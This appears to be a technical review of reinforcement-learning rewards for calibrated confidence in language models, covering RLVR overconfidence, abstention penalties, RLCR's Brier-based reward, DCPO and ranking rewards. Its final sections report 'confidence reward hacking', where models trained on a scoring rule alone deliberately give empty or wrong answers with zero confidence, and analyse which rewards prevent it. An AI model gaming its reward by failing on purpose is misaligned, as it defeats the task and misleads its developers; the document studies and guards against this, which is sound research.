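| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 | 7.4 | 81.3 | 6.0 |
| RLVR | 73.7 | 24.4 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| RLVR with a calibration term | 73.7 | 16.0 | 82.4 | 10.6 |

RLVR produced the most accurate models but left them badly overconfident, as they had been before training. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy and ECE add up to its average confidence. For the smallest model, that sum was about 97% before RLVR and 98% after it, so ECE fell only because accuracy rose. RLVR also had almost no lower-confidence answers to reinforce. Across 64 samples per question, at least 97% of the starting models' CommonsenseQA answers had a probability above 0.99, whether right or wrong.

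To find out why, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in at least 92% of cases, again giving it a probability close to 1. The probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is only weak evidence that the option is right. This may explain some of the advantage of supervised fine-tuning, because models trained that way answered without reasoning.

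The calibration term in the last row of the table pushes the options' probabilities towards equality whenever the answer is wrong. It did not reduce the smallest model's accuracy, but it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.8% to 79.2%.

Confidence that a model states as a number behaves similarly. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with rewards based on whether its answers were right or wrong. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, accuracy rose from 29% to 36% and a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.56. Accuracy and ECE again add up to about 92% both before and after training.

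### Preference training and stated confidence

Training on human preferences can favour confident answers more directly, through the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on two copies of each answer from a reward-model benchmark, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently gave the copy with the higher score a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. In two pairs of public models, stated confidence on CommonsenseQA was also more concentrated at the top of the scale after preference training than before.

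Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When their Llama model answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, ordinary PPO lowered its ECE from 0.21 to 0.17 and raised its accuracy from 72% to 76%. But the prompts in that run included no requests for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little chance to affect training. Another run used the same reward model but added a confidence request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. For the Llama model, its ECE was higher than the ordinary run's in nine of twelve comparisons, and reached 0.22 on CommonsenseQA.

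They tested two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer of each pair and low confidence on the worse one, which reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.12. The other scores the answer without its confidence and compares the score with a running average of past rewards. High confidence then raises the reward for above-average answers and lowers it for below-average ones, which reduced ECE to 0.05. Accuracy was about 77% with either repair.

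But the area under the ROC curve was only 0.56 with the retrained reward model and 0.58 with the running average, no better than under ordinary PPO and close to the 0.5 of a model with constant confidence. The models had become less confident overall without getting better at recognising their mistakes. The bonus is also linear in stated confidence, so, like the absolute difference, it is highest at an extreme, and longer training could undo the gain.

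### Training models to abstain

Telling a model about the penalty has little effect by itself. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty. At the highest penalty, a model that answers everything and is wrong 10% of the time would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains would score zero. Newer models may respond better, but these results suggest that models need training to act on a stated penalty.

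Wu and colleagues tried the obvious training method, which failed. For each mathematics problem, they drew t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and penalised a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model abstained about as often whatever the threshold. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, it abstained too much, and its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward. The reward may be partly responsible, because the average of t/(1 − t) over all thresholds is infinite. A policy that ignores t therefore does best to abstain unless it is certain, although GRPO's rescaling within each group softens this effect.

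A different design worked much better. The model always answered and stated its confidence, and the researchers then withheld answers whose confidence was below the threshold t. The reward was the average score over all thresholds. Accuracy on BeyondAIME was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for right-or-wrong training, and the calibration error fell from 0.56 to 0.18. With only 100 problems, the difference in accuracy means little, but there is no sign that the design made the model less accurate. Some of the skill carried over to SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.56 to 0.70, even though the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

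Mohamadi and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each penalty, a method they call reinforced hesitation. The reward is +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, with λ fixed throughout training. This is the threshold rule with λ = t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They first used logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, a small Qwen3 model answered almost everything and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

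High penalties made training fragile. With λ = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80, and the rate took until step 300 to fall back to 10%. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. A policy can get stuck there because, when every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, a model with 4 billion parameters showed the cost in right answers:

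| Penalty λ | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Going from no penalty to λ = 1 removed 45% of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers per hundred questions, but also about 25 right ones. The λ = 10 model is therefore better than the λ = 1 model only if avoiding one wrong answer is worth losing more than about seven right ones.

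Asking several of these models in turn recovers most of the lost answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious model first and moved to a less cautious one whenever a model abstained. Stopping at the λ = 1 model, this sequence answered 88.5% of problems correctly and 6.9% incorrectly, almost the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

They also trained one model on all the penalties, with λ stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest stated penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. The single model did slightly worse than a model trained on the average penalty of 3.6. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' failed experiment, but the two groups differ on the best alternative, since separately trained models beat a stated-confidence model on MATH whenever mistakes carried a penalty.

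### Who sets the threshold, and how much it would change

Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it causes, but Kalai and colleagues concede that this is impractical, because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They argue that even an arbitrary or random threshold allows fair comparison as long as the instructions state it. That is a good answer for benchmarks, where one model can be tested at many thresholds. It helps less with training, because the method that worked in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments requires the developer to choose a penalty in advance.

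Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" also ignores the size of a mistake and gives no guidance on partial answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept these limits and defend their scheme as a practical improvement on marking with two outcomes.

It is harder to settle how much hallucination is due to accuracy scoring. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text and nobody scores its answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. They use accuracy scoring to explain why later training fails to remove these errors.

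Some errors disappear without any change in scoring. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Improving a model or giving it web search reduces the number of questions it is unsure about. But the proof about guessing applies to every model, including those with web search, so accuracy scoring still favours a guess whenever the search fails.

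Kalai and colleagues did not test whether changing the mainstream benchmarks would change the models that developers build. The closest evidence is the MATH experiment, where a one-point penalty removed nearly half of the wrong answers. Even with a ten-point penalty, the model still answered almost 3% of the problems incorrectly, although it could have abstained.

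## Adding a Brier score to the reward for correct answers

A right-or-wrong reward ignores any confidence the model states, so training gives the model no reason to state it honestly. Damani and colleagues, who presented their method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, add a Brier score to the reward for correct answers. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

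- for a right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- for a wrong answer: −q²

A right answer gets a reward of 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.51 at a confidence of 0.3, while a wrong answer gets −0.81 and −0.09 at the same confidence levels.

### Why the reward favours both honesty and accuracy

If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

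The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the best confidence for an answer is its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right can earn at most 0.49 on average, and one with a 0.4 chance at most 0.16, so no choice of confidence makes the less likely answer the better option.

Damani and colleagues prove this for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, if the bonus for a right answer is large enough. Under the log score, which is unbounded, a deliberately wrong answer can have a higher expected reward than the answer most likely to be right.

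The expected reward, p², always rises with p, but it rises slowly near zero. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. With a right-or-wrong reward, both improvements add 0.1.

The RLCR reward is also a weighted average of the threshold scores proposed by Kalai and colleagues, where the model counts as answering at every threshold t below its stated confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a general family of such averages. A weight of 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. This weight cancels the denominator of the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), which keeps the average penalty finite.

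### The experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 32 answers per question and no KL penalty. GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives every group of answers the same weight. They left out this step because they thought doing so might help the model learn from its worst misjudgements of confidence. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence level.

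One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. A separate run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

For comparison, they trained the same model with a right-or-wrong reward (RLVR) and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also estimated the RLVR model's confidence in three other ways: with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether each answer was right, with a linear probe of the RLVR model's activations, and with the probability the RLVR model gave to the words of its answer.

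| Models trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | Area under ROC curve | Accuracy on six unfamiliar datasets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLVR, linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
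| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The difference of 0.9 points in HotpotQA accuracy is well within the margin of error, which is about three points either way for each model. Two other open models gave similar accuracy results. With OLMo-2, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 under RLVR to 0.09 under RLCR, but with Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Much of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. The RLVR model's stated confidence was close to 1 on almost every answer, which gave it a Brier score of 0.37. A constant confidence of 0.62, RLCR's accuracy, would have scored about 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. RLCR beat the best constant by a wider margin on the altered questions, where a missing paragraph is a visible reason for doubt. Its Brier score there was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the best constant, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.80.

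In mathematics, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR. The second model matched RLCR's ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better (0.78 compared with 0.67), but using it means training and running another large model.

### Separating the reward from the prompt

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR model without the analysis and the RLVR model with it.

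| Model and prompt | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | Average length in tokens | ECE on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 |

Most of the gain comes from the reward. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowered its ECE by only 0.03 on HotpotQA, while the RLCR model kept most of its advantage without one, with responses less than half as long. But the RLCR model had written analyses throughout training, so we can't tell from this test how well the reward would work for a model trained without them.

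In mathematics, the analyses were often generic, so the researchers also tried a supervised warm-up. They had DeepSeek-R1 write detailed analyses of 500 of the base model's solutions, then trained the base model to imitate those analyses before RLCR began. This produced the best calibration in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.08, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

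The model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, apparently because it had learned during training on numerical problems that answers are numbers. The researchers, who first suspected that it had forgotten some of its knowledge, found this when they read its outputs. Adding one line to the prompt that warned the model not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

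### The miscalibration that remains

The proof applies to the questions the model is trained on, and calibration on other questions depends on how well the training generalises. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each HotpotQA question, the model's confidences in the different answers added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar datasets the sums were often above 1, so the model was still overconfident, though much less so than the RLVR model.

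The error can be large. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model answered 12% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.34. Its Brier score was 0.24, worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by stating a confidence of 0.12 every time. On CommonsenseQA, it answered 91% correctly but had an ECE of 0.30 because it was underconfident. Its average confidence was probably about 0.46 on SimpleQA and 0.61 on CommonsenseQA, a small difference given the 79-point gap in accuracy. RLVR had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, but only because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy enough that most of its answers were correct.

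The confidences were still useful for comparing answers. When the model answered the same question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

### Rewarding a model's own option probabilities

A model that chooses from a fixed list already gives each option a probability, so it has no need to state a confidence separately. Let p_a be the probability of option a, and let c_a be 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model samples an option and receives the reward c_a − p_a. A policy-gradient update multiplies this reward by ∇ log p_a, the direction in which option a becomes more likely. The average update is therefore

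Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a

= −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The first line uses p_a ∇ log p_a = ∇p_a, and the second uses the chain rule. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so on average the update is a gradient descent step on the Brier score, scaled by one half. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues give this derivation in *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) and credit the observation to the developer of an open reimplementation of Jev, a commercial decision model.

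Suppose option a is right 70% of the time in a certain kind of case, and the model gives it probability p_a. Its average reward is 0.7 − p_a, which is positive while the model is underconfident, zero at p_a = 0.7 and negative above that. With a right-or-wrong reward, option a would earn 0.7 on average whatever its probability, more than any alternative, so training would push p_a towards 1.

The identity holds only if the update treats the reward as a fixed number, as policy-gradient methods do. The average reward is not a proper score. With two options whose chances are 0.8 and 0.2, the average reward is highest when the model gives the first a probability of 0.65 rather than 0.8. A developer who chose among saved versions of a model by average reward would therefore favour an underconfident one.

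Sampling is useful when the developer learns only the outcome of the chosen option. In an example from Antunes and colleagues, sending a court document to one office reveals whether that office was right, but not which other office would have been. When the right option is known, scoring all the probabilities directly has the same optimum and avoids the random noise of sampling. Antunes and colleagues trained their own models this way, using a sum of log and quadratic scores.

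### Calibration error as a reward

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding a low ECE instead can cause problems even if a developer only wants calibration, because ECE favours a single repeated number and can penalise a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each event has its own probability, spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so if the evaluator groups only identical forecasts, every group contains one event. Its accuracy is 0 or 1, which is at least one third away from the forecast. The error of a forecaster who always says 0.5, by contrast, shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows.

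The problem remains with wider groups. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing each forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, whatever the outcomes are.

Forecasters who make predictions one at a time have another way to lower their calibration error. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, called a measure truthful if honest forecasts come close to minimising the expected penalty, and found that every existing measure was far from truthful in this setting. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) explains how a forecaster can use later, predictable events to cancel earlier bad luck. Suppose 55 of 100 events forecast at 0.5 have happened. If the forecaster then says 0.5 for ten events that are certain not to happen, the record becomes 55 out of 110,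 which is perfect calibration.

Hartline and colleagues also constructed a calibration measure that honest forecasts do minimise. It divides the forecasts into two groups at a random boundary, adds up the errors in each group so that opposite errors cancel, squares the two totals and averages over all boundaries. The measure removes the incentive to lie but would still be a weak reward. In their example with 1,000 events, an honest forecaster beats one who always says 0.5 by about 0.000009 on average, compared with 0.009 under the Brier score. The difference is small because a forecaster who always states the average rate is calibrated by definition, so any sound calibration measure must give that forecaster an error close to zero on a large sample.

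Language models also choose the answer their confidence refers to. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a calibration measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events is not truthful when applied to a forecaster's confidence in its top answer, and gives a corrected version.

### Ranking measures as rewards

A ranking measure scores only the order of the confidences, so a model can't do well by repeating one number. For the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), an evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts the first, then the first two, and so on, and averages the error rates of the accepted sets. If four answers in that order are right, wrong, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, and the AURC is 41.7%. If they are instead wrong, right, right and wrong, the AURC is 58.3%. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5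 in both cases, because that measure gives no extra weight to mistakes among the most confident answers.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) builds a GRPO reward from AURC. Plain AURC assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, so it penalises wrong answers but gives no signal for right ones. The method therefore changes the value for right answers to −1.

Such a reward depends only on how well the confidences are ordered, so 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 earn exactly as much as 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose method CARE trains confidence to identify a large set of reliable answers, acknowledges that its confidences need not match the chance of being right and suggests rescaling them after training. Confidences like these are enough for a developer who has marked answers on which to set a cut-off, but not for a user who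 has no such answers and needs to take a stated 0.8 at face value.

### Training reasoning and confidence separately

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two goals conflict. They consider an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Making right answers more likely then raises the model's average confidence, which is already too high. Lowering average confidence means making high-confidence answers less likely, and those are more often right. They derive from this that the training direction that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that reduces calibration error.

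However, the derivation treats accuracy as fixed while confidence changes. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and its confidence is 0.95 in right answers and 0.85 in wrong ones. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.40. If the share of right answers rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.91, but the gap shrinks to 0.31. When accuracy can change too, making right answers more likely always narrows the gap for an overconfident model, so the conflict disappears.

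RLCR's reward favours right answers less when the model's confidence is low. At confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one, so the difference is 1.8 when q is 0.9 but only 0.2 when q is 0.1. Under RLVR, the difference is always 1. Right answers may therefore get too little reinforcement on problems the model expects to fail. GRPO can restore the scale by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this also enlarges differences in reward that come only from the stated confidence.

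Ma and colleagues replace the joint reward with two separate ones in decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO). The reward for a right answer updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the other reward updates only the tokens that state the confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE |
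|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from output probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR scored 3.9 points below ordinary GRPO. Just asking the GRPO model for a confidence lowered its score by 3.0 points, so the output format may explain part of the loss, although DCPO's output also includes a confidence and its score did not drop. The loss was concentrated on hard problems. On MATH-500, where most answers were right, RLCR scored 90.2% against GRPO's 90.4%, but on the 2024 AIME competition it scored 32.8% against 42.5%. On a hard coding benchmark, it scored 26.7% against 32.0%.

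Accuracy fell less in other experiments. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets, which they divided by difficulty into ten sets of questions. The RLCR reward gave lower accuracy than a right-or-wrong reward on nine of the ten sets, but never by more than 2.2 points. These results and the small deficits that Damani and colleagues found suggest that the joint reward usually lowers accuracy slightly, and sometimes lowers it more on hard problems.

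DCPO's confidence reward has a different flaw. It is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed accuracy, which averages the share of right answers in the group with the answer's own score of 1 or 0. Suppose that 70% of the answers to a question are right and the model can't tell which. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average absolute difference is smallest at the more common target, so the best report is 0.85 instead of 0.7. If only 30% are right, the best report is 0.15. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest average confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, which this reward is not. Tan and colleagues make the same criticism of this reward and of the one based on AURC.

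The measured calibration does not closely match this analysis. When the target is the group's accuracy alone, the best report is close to the true share of right answers. But that version had an average ECE of 0.209, worse than the blended target's 0.128. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of information about individual answers. The blended version also separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR on the 2024 AIME, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 compared with 0.82.

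Separate training can also use the Brier score, and it needs no bonus for right answers if the confidence reward updates only the confidence. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues took a finished RLVR model and applied a Brier reward only to its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but the area under the ROC curve was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained to answer correctly may be a poor starting point for learning confidence, and that learning both together may help. DCPO also trains both at the same time, so its good results are compatible with that explanation.

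## Scoring rules that pay a model to answer wrongly

A proper scoring rule favours honesty when the forecaster cannot choose what to forecast. A weather forecaster has to state a probability for tomorrow's rain, however uncertain the rain is. When a language model answers a question and states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is right, so it chooses the event as well as the probability. It can write nonsense, which is certain to be wrong, and state a confidence of zero.

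If the only reward is the negative Brier score, a model that writes nonsense and gives it a 0% chance of being right earns 0, the highest possible reward. A model that makes a real attempt and accurately reports its chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.09 even when p is 90%. Under the log score, the same attempt earns −0.33 on average and the nonsense again earns 0. Both rules are strictly proper, and the confidence reported for the nonsense is accurate. A real attempt with accurately reported confidence can match that reward only if the answer is certain to be right.

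Damani and colleagues took a model that RLVR had trained to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward for its whole output. Accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and ECE.

### How large the bonus for a right answer must be

A bonus for right answers prevents this only if it is large enough compared with the scoring term. Suppose the best answer a model can find has a 30% chance of being right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer minus twice the Brier loss. At an honest confidence of 0.3, a right answer earns 1 − 2 × 0.7² = 0.02 and a wrong one earns −2 × 0.3² = −0.18. The average is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12, which is worse than the 0 earned by a deliberate error with zero confidence. If the Brier loss counts only once, as in RLCR, the honest attempt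 averages 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09, which is better than the deliberate error.

If the Brier loss counts k times, an honest attempt earns

p − k × p(1 − p) = p × (1 − k(1 − p)),

which is zero at p = 1 − 1/k. For k = 2 the break-even chance is 0.5. With a bonus of 1 and a log score, the honest attempt earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero at about p = 0.65. Below the break-even chance, a deliberate error has the higher expected reward.

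| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Bonus and Brier score | Bonus and double Brier score | Bonus and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Deliberate error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the Brier score alone is the same as using the RLCR reward with one point deducted for every right answer. Counting the Brier loss twice in the RLCR reward is the same as doubling that reward and then deducting one point for every right answer.

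A smaller deduction can help a developer who wants the model to abstain when it is unsure. If the grader marks an abstention as wrong and each right answer earns t points less than under RLCR, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² − tp on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than t. Tan and colleagues propose a construction of this kind, but they place the threshold where the expected reward stops falling as p rises. For the RLCR reward, that point is t/2, which is half the probability needed for an attempt to beat abstaining.

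### The conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues call deliberate errors of this kind confidence reward hacking, and they worked out exactly which rewards rule it out. They describe a reward scheme by two smooth functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) is the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme is non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f(c) rises with confidence and g(c) falls.
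- Proper scoring: if the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c) is highest at c = p.
- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest report, M(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p), rises with p.

A weaker version of the definition allows ties. The ordinary right-or-wrong reward meets only this version, because it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. The first condition is unnecessary, since any scheme that meets the second also meets the first.

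Their theorem replaces the conditions with something easier to check. A scheme is weakly non-hackable exactly when there is a function v(c), never negative, such that

f′(c) = (1 − c) × v(c) and g′(c) = −c × v(c),

and when f is at least as large as g as confidence approaches zero. If v(c) is positive everywhere, the scheme is strictly non-hackable. (The paper uses a function h with the opposite sign.)

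The formulas for the slopes follow from requiring that the expected reward be highest when the model reports c = p. A small increase in c changes the expected reward at the rate p × f′(c) + (1 − p) × g′(c), so this rate must be zero at c = p. The function v(c) measures how heavily the scheme penalises misreporting near c. For the RLCR reward it is 2 everywhere, and for the log score it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

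The comparison at zero confidence follows from the best-effort requirement that greater accuracy should increase the expected reward. Differentiating M(p) and applying the slope formulas gives M′(p) = f(p) − g(p), so the requirement holds only where a right answer earns more than a wrong one given with the same confidence. This gap grows with confidence at the rate v(c), so a developer needs to check it only near zero confidence, where it is smallest. Under RLCR, both rewards approach 0 there, so the scheme only just passes. The double Brier loss fails because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the log score, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero, so no finite bonus can make up for it.

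Because the gap never shrinks as confidence rises, M(p) is convex. Its maximum on any interval is therefore at one end, so a model gains most either by making its best attempt or by making sure it fails.

The proof by Damani and colleagues for bounded scoring rules uses the same comparison. It requires that, at every confidence c, the scoring loss on a right answer exceed the loss on a wrong answer by no more than the bonus. The difference between the two losses is 1 − 2c for the Brier score and ln((1 − c)/c) for the log score.

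But being bounded is neither sufficient nor necessary for a rule to pass. The double Brier loss is bounded but fails with a bonus of 1. The Brier-log hybrid, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), passes even though its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. That penalty does no harm because it applies only to wrong answers, whereas the log score also puts no limit on the penalty for right answers given with low confidence.

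### Building safe rewards from the threshold exam

Every non-hackable scheme is closely related to the exam proposed by Kalai and colleagues, where a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model that states confidence c answers at every threshold t below c, averaging the exams with a weight w(t) gives

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt.

With the weight 2(1 − t), the first integral is 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)². In the second, the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². These are the RLCR rewards for a correct and an incorrect answer, respectively. Giving every threshold the same weight produces the Brier-log hybrid.

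Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weight gives a weakly non-hackable scheme, as long as the first integral is finite. Conversely, every weakly non-hackable scheme is an average of this kind plus two constants, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the other. A wrong answer never earns points in any of the exams, and a model that states zero confidence abstains from all of them, so a model gains nothing from a deliberate error unless the constants favour wrong answers.

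### What happened in training

In their main experiments, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on two mathematics datasets and two versions of HotpotQA. In one HotpotQA version, they kept both relevant paragraphs for easy questions, removed one for medium questions, and removed both for hard questions, which the model could then answer only from memory. When the Brier or log score was the only reward for the answer and confidence, accuracy was at most 0.03% on every dataset. The other rewards in their table include a bonus of 1 for a right answer.

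| Accuracy after training (%) | Right-or-wrong reward | Bonus and Brier score | Bonus and double Brier score | Bonus and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
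| Altered HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| Altered HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| Altered HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

The differences between datasets roughly follow the break-even chances. With a right-or-wrong reward, overall accuracy was 67% on BigMath and 66% on the original HotpotQA, just above the log score's break-even chance of 65%. On DeepMath and the altered HotpotQA it was 42%, below both break-even chances. If a model can't tell which questions it will get wrong, it can only rely on its average accuracy, which on DeepMath is low enough that answering every question wrongly earns more reward. On the altered HotpotQA, the model can tell which questions are hard because a paragraph is missing, so it can be more selective about which ones it answers wrongly on purpose.

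Four datasets are too few to confirm this explanation, and one result doesn't fit it well. On hard BigMath questions, a deliberate error would often have scored better under the double Brier loss, yet accuracy hardly fell. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will find the exploit.

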